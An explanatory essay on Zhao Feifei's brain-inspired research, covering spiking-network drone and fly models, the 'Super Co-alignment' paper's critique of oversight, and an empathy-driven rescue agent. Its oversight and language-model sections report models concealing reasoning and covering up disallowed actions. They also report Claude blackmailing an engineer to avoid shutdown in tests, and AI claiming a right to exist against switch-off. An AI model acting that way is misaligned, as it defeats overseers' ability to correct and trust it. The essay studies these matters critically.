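# Zhao Feifei on brain-inspired moral AI and human-AI co-alignment

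## Zhao Feifei's career and the brain-inspired approach to AI

Zhao Feifei (赵菲菲) is an AI researcher and associate professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. Zhao works there in the laboratory of Yi Zeng, a professor who models AI systems on the brain and advises the United Nations on AI. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), which Zhao wrote with Zeng and colleagues, argues that people cannot keep a superintelligence safe only by supervising it from outside. Zhao's other work on AI safety is a series of small simulated agents meant to show that something like empathy can make a machine act well unprompted.

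Zhao worked on brain-inspired AI before turning to safety. On BrainCog, the laboratory's website, Zhao lists interests in brain-inspired evolution and development and decision-making in spiking neural networks (networks whose units communicate by brief pulses, as biological neurons do). The list also includes social robotics, but not ethics. The stated long-term goal is to work out how brains evolve and develop, and to use the results to steer drones, singly and in swarms. A biography in Han, Zhao and colleagues' *Developmental Plasticity-inspired Adaptive Pruning for Deep Spiking and Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) dates Zhao's doctorate to 2019 and adds an interest in empathy-driven AI ethics and safety.

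Since 2025, Zhao's papers have listed three more affiliations. The first, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), is a research body under the city's economy and information technology bureau, according to Liu Chao Lab, a partner group at Beijing Normal University. It opened in September 2024 and is not on the list of founding members of China's national counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, though the Institute of Automation is, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). The second is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which the Institute of Automation runs with Peking University and Beijing Normal University. The third is Long-term AI, a Beijing centre. According to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, Yi Zeng is founding dean of Beijing-AISI, director of the Key Laboratory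 and founding director of Long-term AI. Zhao's four affiliations therefore mostly trace back to one research group.

### Superalignment and the usual answers to it

Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions and values when those systems are much smarter than humans. Ordinary alignment relies on people being able to tell good work from bad, but a superintelligent system would produce work that nobody could check without help.

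Much of the research tries to extend human judgement. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI on work they cannot easily judge. Two AI systems might debate a question in front of a human judge, or one model might criticize another's code so that a human reviewer knows where to look. Weak-to-strong generalization means training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that the stronger model does better than its supervisor. In these experiments, the weak model represents future human supervisors.

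Both approaches rely on a human, or a proxy for the human, to supervise the AI. The research aims in Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* include combining "external supervision and internal mechanism". Zhao's group has something unusual to contribute to the internal mechanism.

Zhao also works on the external half. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 large language models across 94 kinds of risk. Zhao was co-first author with Haibo Tong and co-corresponding author with Yi Zeng. Nearly all the models did well on plainly harmful content and much worse on autonomous action, scientific misuse and social manipulation. The team attributes this to models having learned to avoid forbidden wording without representing the consequences of what they do. This explanation fits the group's existing view of outside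 constraints, but the scores alone can't establish it.

### Yi Zeng's laboratory and the idea of a self

Yi Zeng's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab officially started in April 2015, though its oldest group dates from 2013. Of its three original groups, one simulated the brain at every scale from ion channels to behaviour, one worked on information processing, and one worked on robots. The lab's early statement of its aims is about reaching human-level intelligence and does not mention morality.

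The moral programme rests on Yi Zeng's view, given in an interview for Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, that today's AI systems process information without really understanding it. Zeng thinks understanding needs a self, and that safe AI should therefore start from one. Zeng's lecture slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, set out a sequence that starts with a machine's perception of itself. The later steps are telling itself from others, cognitive empathy, emotional empathy and altruism, and then moral intuition, reasoning and decisions. The slides label one end of the sequence passive and the other active, and match steps in it to the laboratory's models, including a robot that recognises itself in a mirror and a robot model of pain. The laboratory's stated ambition goes well beyond these models. Its BrainCog home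 page presents BORN, an AI engine under development there, as a path to a living general intelligence that would be "a moral member of the future symbiotic society".

Two steps on this route, theory of mind and emotional empathy, are easy to confuse. Theory of mind, which the group's papers also call cognitive empathy, is the ability to infer what others believe, want or will do. Emotional (or affective) empathy is sharing what they feel. Suppose a friend walks out of an exam smiling, but you have already seen the results and know that she failed. Theory of mind lets you work out that she thinks she passed and is about to phone her parents with good news. The sinking feeling you get when she finds out is emotional empathy. People can have one without much of the other. A good con artist infers what victims believe but feels nothing for them, which is why theory of mind alone would not make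 an AI safe.

### Spiking neurons and how they learn

In most artificial neural networks, including the ones behind chatbots, each unit passes a number to the next. A spiking neuron passes on either a pulse or nothing. Charge builds up in it as input arrives, and in most versions some of the charge leaks away again. When the charge reaches a threshold the neuron fires, and then it resets and starts over. The standard "leaky" version needs one line of mathematics:

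τ · dV/dt = −V + I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, I is the incoming current, and the time constant τ sets how slowly the charge leaks. Because the pulses are all alike, they can carry information only through their number and timing. A strong stimulus, for example, can make a neuron fire earlier than a weak one would.

Timing also drives learning through spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which changes a connection according to which of its two neurons fired first. Suppose neuron A responds to an obstacle on the left and neuron B triggers a move to the right. If B fires just after A, A may have helped cause it, so the connection from A to B gets stronger. If B fires first, the connection weakens. With the constants Zhao, Zeng and Xu chose in *A Brain-Inspired Decision-Making Spiking Neural Network* (2018), the connection's strength increases by about 0.72 if B fires 5 milliseconds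 after A, but only by about 0.13 if B fires 40 milliseconds after A. It decreases by about 0.70 if B fires 5 milliseconds before A.

Reward-modulated STDP (R-STDP) adds a reward signal to STDP, which alone doesn't account for whether moving right was a good idea. Because the consequences of an action usually appear after the neurons have stopped firing, R-STDP first stores each timing-based change in an eligibility trace, which fades with time. When a reward signal arrives, the network multiplies it by what is left in the trace and changes the connection by the result. Suppose the 0.72 has faded to 0.5 by the time the drone clears the obstacle. A reward of 1 then strengthens the connection by 0.5, a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a punishment of −1 weakens it by 0.5.

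### Two small brains for a drone

The 2018 paper, with Zhao as first author, describes a model of how the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia (a cluster of structures deep in the brain) choose between actions. The model has 11 modules, each named after a brain area and connected according to the anatomical diagram. The central two represent groups of cells in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives input from the cortex. One group sends a "go" signal for an action, and the other sends a competing "no go" signal.

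Zhao and colleagues used the model to fly a real drone through a window. A preprocessing step sorts each camera image into one of 14 situations by where the window appears, then activates the one neuron for that situation. Activity then passes through the modules to four neurons for left, up, right and down, and the drone moves in the direction of whichever fires first. The paper's rule for sizing the modules gives a network of 148 neurons in total.

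After each move, the program scores the new picture and subtracts the old score. The difference stands in for dopamine, which in animals signals whether things went better or worse than expected. If the score improved, the program doubles the connection from that situation to the "go" cells for that move and halves the connection to the "no go" cells. Otherwise, it does the reverse. This rule works alongside STDP.

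The drone found the right move for every situation within three tries. Zhao and colleagues also compared the spiking model with their earlier model of the same circuit, which used no spiking neurons. Over 15 runs from each corner of the window, the spiking version needed slightly fewer steps. The result is modest because the researchers defined the situations and the scoring by hand, so the drone only had to learn a table of 14 situations and four moves. They also claimed to beat standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), but they cited their earlier paper for this and ran no new comparison.

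The second model copies a fruit fly and could be checked against animal data. In the original experiments, flies learned that an upright green T was safe and that an inverted blue T brought heat. The experimenters then swapped the colours, so flies had to choose between an inverted green T and an upright blue one. Normal flies follow whichever cue is more vivid, and they switch sharply from shape to colour as the colour gets stronger. Flies with a defective mushroom body, a learning centre in the insect brain, shift only gradually.

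Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *A neural algorithm for Drosophila linear and nonlinear decision-making*, reproduced the fruit fly's linear and nonlinear decision-making with two circuits and a conflict detector that switches between them. The simple circuit produces a gradual choice curve. In the other, dopamine opens a gate for the first 100 milliseconds to let the stronger cue through, and then an inhibitory neuron suppresses the weaker one. Cues of strength 9 and 10 nearly tie in the simple circuit, but the second circuit clearly favours the stronger cue. Removing the dopamine made the choices unstable, and removing the inhibitory neuron as well brought back the gradual curve.

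The model matches the overall pattern of the flies' behaviour more closely than the exact values. It switches cues when colour and form are equally vivid, at a colour intensity of 1, while flies switch at 0.8. It starts to learn colours at an intensity of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the flies. Zhao and colleagues attribute these differences to giving the model numbers instead of real images. In a drone test, where a projected red fist replaced the heat used with the flies, the model learned each pattern after at most one mistake. When the experimenters reversed the rule, it usually relearned after two mistakes.

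### Networks that prune themselves

A young child's brain has far more connections than it will keep, and it gradually discards the ones it rarely uses. Zhao and Zeng (2021), in *Dynamically Optimizing Network Structure Based on Synaptic Pruning in the Brain*, turned this into a procedure for ordinary, non-spiking networks. In every round of training, the program marks the weakest connections. It deletes a connection only after marking it many rounds in a row, which protects connections that are only briefly weak. In a network with 500 hidden units trained to recognize handwritten digits, the method removed 88% of the connections while accuracy rose from 96.15% to 96.84%.

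Han and colleagues, with Zhao as co-first author, extended the idea to deep networks, both spiking and conventional. They evaluate each connection by the recent activity of the neurons at its two ends, and give each neuron and connection a survival score that falls with disuse. Those whose score drops below zero are permanently removed. On a set of hand gestures recorded by a motion-sensitive camera, a spiking network's accuracy rose from 97.83% to 98.56%, while its estimated energy use fell to about 36% of the original. The energy estimate is calculated from the number of remaining connections, not measured on a chip.

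The gains did not extend to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where removing about half of a spiking network's connections reduced accuracy by 5.33 percentage points. On the smaller tasks, accuracy peaked at around 60% pruning, which the paper also presents as a sign of biological realism because children lose about half of their surplus connections. That analogy seems too loose to be strong evidence.

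### BrainCog and what carried over

Much of this work is included in BrainCog, the laboratory's open-source software. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Brain-Cog*, with Zhao as one of five co-first authors. The software runs on PyTorch, a standard toolkit for deep learning, and offers neuron models, learning rules (STDP and R-STDP among them) and brain areas that researchers can combine. At publication, its circuits corresponded to 28 areas of the mammalian brain. It includes the fruit-fly model and a decision-making network that plays the game Flappy Bird and steers drones. It also has a first set of components for social cognition, which robots used to pass a mirror test and a simple theory-of-mind task about safety.

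Zhao's later moral agents use two ideas from the earlier drone work. The first is to build a network from separate modules named after brain areas, so that a reader can identify the neurons that represent an action or a reward. These names overstate the resemblance to the brain. The drone's whole "striatum" had 112 neurons and resembled the real one mainly in how it was connected. The second idea is to treat dopamine as a learning signal, a number that rises when things improve and strengthens the connections behind the last action. For the drone, that number was based on the position of a window in a picture. The same kind of network can learn to help another agent if the number is based on that agent's distress.

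## The case for human-AI co-alignment

The argument for co-alignment comes from *Redefining Superalignment* (2025), by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues. The first version, dated 24 April, listed Zhao Feifei first of 14 authors. The second, a day later, listed Yi Zeng first and Zhao second. By the fifth, on 28 June, the paper had 16 authors and a new title, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. Searches found no later version, journal publication or substantial criticism of the paper.

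Much of the argument is recognisably Zeng's. The sequence from self to empathy to morality also appears in Zeng's lecture slides, and the principles for living with a superintelligence come from a paper by Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun. Zhao's most distinct contribution is probably the experimental work that the paper cites as a first step, especially a small network with a form of empathy.

### Where oversight might fail

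Zeng and colleagues begin their critique with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots that has people compare a model's answers and then trains the model to give the kind they prefer. They expect this method to fail with a superintelligence, because people could no longer tell which answer was better. Few researchers would disagree, and research on scalable oversight exists for this reason. But people can sometimes check work that they could never have produced, such as a proof that a computer verifies line by line. Their argument is much stronger for something like a 50-year economic plan, where the mistakes show up too late.

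Mai et al. (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose keeping people involved by training a superhuman model to split a hard task into pieces that people can still guide. The plan depends on what they call part-to-complete generalization, the hypothesis that if the solution to each piece is aligned, the whole solution will be too. They say researchers still need to measure this. The hypothesis could easily fail, since someone could gather the materials for a bomb through purchases that each look harmless.

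A strong model might also deceive a weak supervisor without the supervisor ever noticing. Later evidence supports this concern. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other systems have also tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team is responding by inspecting models' internal activity directly. If this works, a supervisor could detect deception without being as capable as the model.

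Zeng and colleagues go further when they write that supervision signals "represent the ceiling of alignment". Taken strictly, this was already doubtful in 2023. For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and the student outperformed its supervisor. They measured how much of the gap the student had closed:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

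The "ceiling" here is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 80%, and the same strong model 90% after training on correct labels. The student has recovered two-thirds of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. It can do this because it learned a great deal in its earlier training. The labels mostly serve to identify the task, so the student doesn't have to copy every mistake in them.

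Zeng and colleagues cite this result, along with later work that extended the method to training on preferences and studied which data help. A looser version of their claim could still be true, because the result comes from scoring GPT-4 on tasks with known answers, and a model can answer correctly without caring about anyone.

The critique also addresses a more ambitious goal than the one OpenAI's researchers set. They planned to align the first model capable of automating alignment research well enough that it could do that research safely and then help align its successors. To refute this plan, a critic would need to show that weak-to-strong training fails on this first model, or that handing alignment research over to it goes wrong. Zeng and colleagues argue directly about superintelligence and don't address the handover.

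The June version adds that a true superintelligence may not accept the role of learner. Zeng and colleagues say the "unidirectional imposition of human values" cannot accommodate its autonomy. This seems to assume that alignment has already failed, since a successfully trained system would want to keep learning from people. And if alignment had failed, a system that rejected instruction might reject negotiation too.

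Assistance games, an approach included in their own survey of the field, do give an AI a reason to keep learning. The AI is unsure what people want and treats people's behaviour as evidence about it. This also addresses another of their complaints, that current methods fix the objective in advance. But the AI has less incentive to learn as it becomes more certain, so assistance games don't settle the matter either.

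### Oversight from outside and empathy from inside

Zeng and colleagues want to keep external oversight and add a second source of good behaviour inside the machine. They outline, but do not test, a form of external oversight in which software would do most of the checking. An automated evaluator would test a system in many ways, find where its values had gone wrong, diagnose the cause and correct it. It would also explain its findings so that people could improve their own instructions. Safeguards would differ for AI at different stages of development and change as human values change. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that an algorithm could learn how human morality progresses and predict where it is going.

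Zeng and colleagues want external oversight to provide "inviolable red lines", but they also want the AI to "automatically reconstruct safety boundaries" through its own reasoning. This is an important gap in the outline, because a boundary that the AI can redraw doesn't sound inviolable. A human veto would fix this, and the text under the earlier title had something like one. Its framework combined automated red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) with "human-centered ultimate decision". In version 5, that phrase remains only in the abstract.

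Zeng and colleagues base the internal half, which they call intrinsic proactive alignment, on an account of how morality arose in animals. Drawing on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, they trace morality to mothers' care for their young, which social life gradually extended to mates, kin and the wider group. In this account, fear of separation and exclusion discouraged antisocial behaviour, while affection and approval rewarded social behaviour.

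They want to give machines the abilities that made this possible, in much the same order as in Zeng's slides. To develop a self, the machine would perceive its own body, accumulate experiences, and learn what it can do and how its actions affect others. It could then draw on that experience for theory of mind and emotional empathy. They expect these abilities to lead to moral intuition and reasoning, and eventually to machines that help without being asked.

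The analogy with mammals leaves out the motive. Caring for offspring evolved because offspring carry their parents' genes. A machine with the same abilities has no such history, so its designers would have to supply the motive, which brings back much of the original alignment problem. Zeng and colleagues also hope that a machine with empathy would follow the golden rule and treat others as it would want to be treated. That rule works fairly well between people because they want similar things, but an AI that could be erased and restored from a backup might wrongly infer that death matters little to humans.

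Version 5 adds a philosophical argument for starting with the self, drawing on Descartes and the Ming dynasty Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming. Descartes held that a thinker can be certain of its own existence. Wang held that people have an innate knowledge of good and evil, and that anyone who truly knows what is right will act on it. Zeng and colleagues conclude that thinking requires a self, and that an AI without one cannot understand good and evil.

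Descartes offers weak support for this. His argument works only in the first person, so it gives an observer no way to tell whether something else is thinking. The 18th-century physicist Georg Lichtenberg also objected that Descartes had shown only that thinking occurs, as lightning does, and not that a self does it. Wang offers better support, because on his view an AI that recites moral rules and then breaks them has not understood them. But he was describing knowledge that people already have. Nothing in his view implies that a machine that gained a self would also gain this knowledge, and having a self does not prevent people from being cruel.

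Zeng and colleagues don't claim that internal alignment alone would be enough. They give the example of an AI with good theory of mind, which will understand better what people want but will also be better at deceiving them. They cite research in which language models understood false beliefs and induced them in other agents. They rely on empathy to make the AI use this skill kindly, and on fixed principles and real-time human oversight in case empathy fails. People would also set priorities in moral dilemmas, where the AI's idea of justice might differ from theirs. Empathy should also help oversight, because a system that doesn't understand what harm is may follow a safety rule only superficially.

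The authors compare today's AI to a child and want to teach it empathy now, while people can still control it. They expect the lesson to last as AI becomes more powerful. They cite two small agent models as early steps, one based on empathy and the other on theory of mind and self-imagination.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that alignment would last, by applying natural selection to populations of AI systems. While those systems need people to restore them, they gain from benefiting people, and they gain more when the human population is larger. Once they can sustain their growth without human help, alignment that began under human control may gradually disappear. Raising one machine well doesn't answer this argument, because it concerns which machines multiply.

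### Values for a shared society

The final part of the proposal concerns life after superintelligence arrives. Zeng and colleagues call the goal a sustainable symbiotic society, in which humans and advanced AI coexist under values they have shaped together. The principles for this society come from *Principles on symbiosis for natural life and living artificial intelligence* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2025).

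| Who should follow them | Principles, as Zeng and colleagues summarise them |
|---|---|
| Humans | Respect for life; empathy; respect for AI's privacy; avoiding bias and discrimination; creators' responsibility; legal adaptation |
| Human-level AI and superintelligence | Empathy and altruism; ensuring safety; respect for privacy; avoiding bias and misunderstanding of humans; common morality and ethics; constraint mechanisms; existence protection, among others |
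| Both | Trusting each other and working together; respecting each other's values, rights and autonomy; accepting different kinds of intelligence; helping the symbiosis to last |

Zeng and colleagues expect advanced AI to ask for rights, including privacy, dignity and continued existence. A right to exist could conflict with oversight in an emergency, when switching off a dangerous system may be the only way to stop it. The principles for AI include "constraint mechanisms", but Zeng and colleagues don't explain whether oversight or the right to exist should take priority.

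Co-alignment differs from a plan to improve only AI because humans would have to change their own values too. The authors acknowledge that failure by either side would mean failure for both. They call the principles a very initial design, which generations of humans and AI should revise together. The principles apply only to AI that has reached at least human level, since weaker systems could not help design them, so negotiations would begin at about the time people were losing the power to enforce their demands.

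It is also unclear how much of human morality would survive. Zeng and colleagues see "no reasonable logic" for a superintelligence to keep conventional human values, because it would be able and willing to improve on them. Yet in the same paragraph they envision one that remains "fundamentally human-centric" and treats people with humility and respect. Reading the first statement as a forecast and the second as a hope doesn't fully reconcile them, because the first also covers what a superintelligence *should* do. On a more charitable reading, "conventional" could refer only to the flawed parts of human values. The superintelligence would then go on caring about people while discarding their biases and selfishness, as Zeng and colleagues explicitly want. But it would also decide which human values count as biases, and people who disagreed would need some way to overrule it.

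In the abstract of the June revision, Zeng and colleagues write that humans and "living AI" should shape the values of their common society together, and they criticise the one-way imposition of human values. However, one small edit to the earlier abstract gives human well-being more weight, changing the AI from "considering" it to "prioritizing" it.

If people's values will also change, someone has to judge whether the change is healthy. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where AI systems change the preferences and values that people use to judge them. If alignment means matching human values, an AI could become better aligned by changing those values. Co-alignment makes this harder to spot because it intends some change in human values. Suppose that, after ten years with an AI companion, a man comes to believe that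 it deserves a vote. He may have learned something about it, or it may have talked him into believing this. Zeng and colleagues give no test for telling which happened.

### Evidence from language models

Research on language models is relevant to the claim that an AI behaves better when it understands why it should. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values.

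More surprisingly, training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked as well as training on a set 28 times as large in which the AI faced the dilemma itself. It also improved behaviour more on a broader test, where training on close imitations of the original dilemmas had been less useful.

These results support Zeng and colleagues' doubts about teaching an AI only by dos and don'ts, but they don't show that an AI needs empathy or a self modelled on the brain. Claude learned from text, with no body to perceive and no built-in circuit for sharing distress. The researchers also chose the training material and filtered the answers, so external supervision produced something that looks like an internal disposition. The two halves of the framework may therefore be harder to separate than Zeng and colleagues suggest.

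The character a language model takes itself to be may affect what it does. In experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a different name. Models trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, answered differently depending on whether a question asked what Claude thinks or "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not fully attached to the Claude persona. A persona is a kind of self, though very different from a robot's sense of its own body.

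Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited range of situations and that the methods may work less well on more capable models. Seven months later, Lindsey was more pessimistic, saying that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This casts some doubt on a plan that needs empathy learned early to last until superintelligence.

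Anthropic relies on human oversight as well as Claude's character. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it asks Claude generally to put safety ahead of its own ethical judgement when the two conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic says this priority is needed because today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values. In one sample from Kutasov and colleagues' tests, a model trained on the advice conversations considers blackmailing an engineer who is about to wipe it, but rejects the idea and accepts the wipe as a legitimate company decision. A superintelligence in Zeng and colleagues' symbiotic society might instead appeal to its right to exist.

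## A spiking network that treats another's distress as its own

*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Affective Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the empathy model that Zeng and colleagues cite as an early step towards intrinsic proactive alignment. The model is a spiking network with about 16,000 parameters. It controls a simulated agent that can go straight to its own goal or detour to rescue another agent. The researchers wanted the agent to help because it shares the other's distress, without a rule requiring it to. Zhao Feifei is one of four co-first authors. The team revised the paper in November 2025, and *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* has accepted it.

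### The rescue model of 2022

The idea came from an earlier model by the same laboratory. In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (2022), Feng, Zeng and Lu gave an agent an artificial version of pain. Zhao Feifei was not an author, but the acknowledgements thank Zhao for discussions.

The agent constantly predicts where its next move will take it. If it hits a dangerous object, its controls go wrong, so that a command to go right moves it left. The prediction then fails, and the model treats this error as pain. The agent turns from green to red, and it can see its own colour. Over 100 rounds of training, STDP links the neurons that respond to seeing red with those that produce the red colour, which are already connected to the pain neurons. After that, seeing another agent turn red activates the observer's own pain neurons. A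 separate group, the "anti-mirror" neurons, fires only when the agent itself is in pain. This lets the network distinguish its own pain from another's, and is why the observer doesn't turn red too.

The rescue task copies an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions. Agent B is stuck in a danger zone, and the switch that frees it is on agent A's side. When A touches the switch by accident, B escapes and turns green, A's shared pain stops, and A learns to head for the switch. But A has no task of its own here, so it gives up very little by helping.

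### How relief becomes a reward

Zhao and colleagues kept the colours and gave A a competing goal. A first wanders and experiences its own distress. Its emotion neurons fire, then its mirror neurons, then the neurons that register its change of colour, and STDP strengthens the connections between them in both directions. When B later turns red, A's neurons fire in the reverse order, ending with the same emotion neurons.

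These neurons suppress a group of dopamine neurons. As in Zhao's drone, dopamine represents the gap between what happened and what the network expected:

δ(t) = S(t) − P(t)

P(t+1) = P(t) + β · δ(t)

DA_in-emp = α · δ(t)

S is the dopamine neurons' firing rate, and P is the network's expected rate. The constant β, set at 0.2, controls how quickly P adjusts to S, and α, set at 30, scales the result into a reward.

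Suppose P has settled at 0.2 while B is in distress, and a rescue lets the dopamine neurons fire at 0.5. The difference is 0.3, so the reward is 9. P then rises to 0.26, which makes the next reward 7.2, and the reward keeps shrinking. When B gets into trouble, A's signal turns negative, but it fades if B stays in trouble, because P falls too. By these equations, A reacts to changes in B's distress and would get used to distress that it couldn't relieve.

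The network adds the result to the reward for A's own task:

R_moral = R_self-task + DA_in-emp

Each step costs A 1 point, and reaching its own goal earns 10. R-STDP then uses the total to adjust the connections between the neurons that represent A's situation and those that choose its next move:

Δe = −e/τ_e + Δw_STDP

Δw = R_moral · Δe

e is the eligibility trace, τ_e sets how fast it fades, and Δw_STDP is the change that spike timing alone would make. As printed, the rule multiplies the reward by the latest change in the trace, whereas the usual version uses the trace itself. If a step has a penalty of 1 point and brings relief worth 9, R_moral is 8, and the connections that produced the step get stronger. A's situation includes whether it currently shares B's distress, so A can learn one route for when B is safe and another for when B needs help.

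The two versions of the paper justify this reward differently. The 2024 abstract appeals to utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much total welfare they produce. The revision appeals to a duty: "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress." Both describe a reward that combines empathy with the agent's own task, so the justification seems to have changed more than the mathematics. Neither label fits the formula very well. A duty to help shouldn't lapse because the detour is long, but when the two terms are added, a large enough loss on the task can always outweigh the empathy term. A utilitarian sum would also include B's welfare, whereas both terms here belong to A.

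### Rescue in the grid

Zhao and colleagues varied A's empathy by adding inhibitory inputs to some of its emotion neurons, and measured it by how much the neurons for negative emotion still fired. With full empathy, A turned back to help even when it was very close to its own goal. With no empathy, it ignored B even when the rescue point was two squares away and its own goal was four squares away.

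Between these extremes, helping rose with empathy. After training, A helped in 10 out of every 10 episodes at 95% empathy, in 5 to 9 at 70%, in 3 to 6 at 45%, and in none at 10%. The researchers also calculated how much of the reward came from empathy:

altruistic preference = DA_in-emp / (DA_in-emp + R_self-task)

A starts to help when this share passes 0.473. Its own goal is worth 10, so the empathy reward must be about 9 at that point (9 / (9 + 10) ≈ 0.47). That is a large reward, given that helping only delays A's own task. Much of it probably offsets the points A loses by taking the detour. Agents that ignored B lost an average of 5 points, compared with about 12 for helpers in a later test.

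The threshold therefore depends on the grid. At 80% empathy or more, A almost always helped, however far away the rescue point was. At middle levels, it helped much less often as the distance grew. Zhao and colleagues compare the first pattern to moral intuition and the second to moral reasoning. "Reasoning" seems too strong a word for a network that has learned when the relief isn't worth the detour.

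### Clearing snow together

In a second experiment, three agents shared a grid with ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gave every agent 6 points but took 4 from the agent that cleared it. That agent still gained 2 points, but it would have gained 6 if another agent had cleared the drift. The snow put all the agents in distress at the start, and clearing a drift caused further distress to the agent that did it. The other agents could share this further distress.

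With full empathy, the agents cleared about 8.5 drifts on average. Zhao and colleagues compared them with agents trained by four other methods:

| Method | How it works | Drifts cleared |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Standard reinforcement learning from the agent's own reward | 4.28 |
| Empathic DQN | The agent uses its own policy to infer another's state | 4.59 |
| Inequity aversion | The reward includes a dislike of unequal outcomes | 6.2 |
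| Prosocial agents | Agents share their rewards during training | 6.71 |
| Spiking empathy model | Another's distress lowers the agent's own dopamine | 8.5 |

Understanding others added little in this comparison. Zhao and colleagues point out that empathic DQN did far worse than the methods that act directly on the reward. But comparing the spiking network with DQN doesn't isolate the effect of empathy. With its empathy set to zero, the spiking network cleared only 0.29 drifts, far fewer than DQN, which has no empathy either, so the two must differ in other ways that affect how well they learn this game. The rise from 0.29 to 8.5 within the spiking model is better evidence that the empathy signal matters.

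The researchers then restricted how much of the 8×8 grid each agent could see:

| Empathy level | Full view | 5×5 view | 3×3 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.53 | 8.22 | 6.79 |
| 75% | 8.42 | 7.89 | 5.99 |
| 50% | 4.60 | 6.00 | 4.91 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 2.12 | 0.95 |
| 0% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Highly empathic agents cleared less snow as their view shrank, because they could not share the distress of others outside it. Agents at 50% empathy did better with either restricted view than with the full one. Zhao and colleagues think these agents had been relying on others to do the work, and that seeing less of the others made them do it themselves.

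Games between two agents with different empathy levels support this explanation. An agent with 75% empathy often left the work to a partner with 100%. With a partner at 50%, it tended to wait until the partner had cleared a drift and shown distress before taking a turn. When its partner had little or no empathy and rarely cleared anything, it worked steadily. If several agents with low empathy met at a drift, they could all wait for one another and leave it uncleared.

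An agent at 100% kept clearing no matter what its partner did, which makes it easy to exploit. Zhao and colleagues' agents respond to distress without keeping track of who has helped before. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with agents that help by giving gifts but adjust how much they give based on the relationships they have learned.

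### Fake distress and two robots

Responding to a visible sign also makes the agent easy to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a version of B that had a 50% probability of turning red while safe and kept wandering back into danger after each rescue. In ten trials of up to 100 steps, A, at 95% empathy, made 124 useful rescues and 63 wasted ones, and reached its own goal in only four trials. The false signals were only part of the reason, because B's real emergencies alone could have kept A busy.

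The researchers then made A check B's surroundings against its own experience of what causes distress. If B was red but nothing near it looked dangerous, A ignored it. Wasted rescues fell to zero, and A reached its goal in all ten trials. Useful rescues fell to 12, largely because a trial ended once A reached its goal. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence worked because the deception was crude. A better deceiver could stand next to a real hazard and pretend to be hurt.

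They also tried the model on two Nao robots, which are small humanoids. A person bent the blue robot's arm, and the robot learned to associate the forced movement with pain. When someone bent the red robot's arm, the blue one called out "Stop it!" The researchers had fed the red robot's joint signals directly into the blue robot's perception neurons, as if the arm were its own, so it did not have to see what was happening. This skips the difficult step of working out from the outside that someone else is in pain. A robot would need that step to empathise with people, who have no joint signals to share with it.

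### Is the altruism intrinsic?

Zhao and colleagues describe the agent's motive as intrinsic and contrast it with external rules. Feng, Zeng and Lu had already argued that the reward in their rescue task was not preset by people, because it came from the agent's internal model.

This is partly right. Nobody told A that red on another agent was bad. It learned what red meant from its own distress, and if distress had turned agents blue, it could have learned to respond to blue. But the designers decided that distress would suppress dopamine and that dopamine would count as reward. They also chose the multiplier, α. If they had set it to 10 instead of 30, relief worth 9 points would have been worth only 3, and A would probably have left B where it was. *Learning Machine Morality (2023)* discusses "intrinsic rewards" built from moral frameworks as a way to combine principles people choose with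 behaviour agents learn. That description fits this model better than a contrast between inner motives and outside rules.

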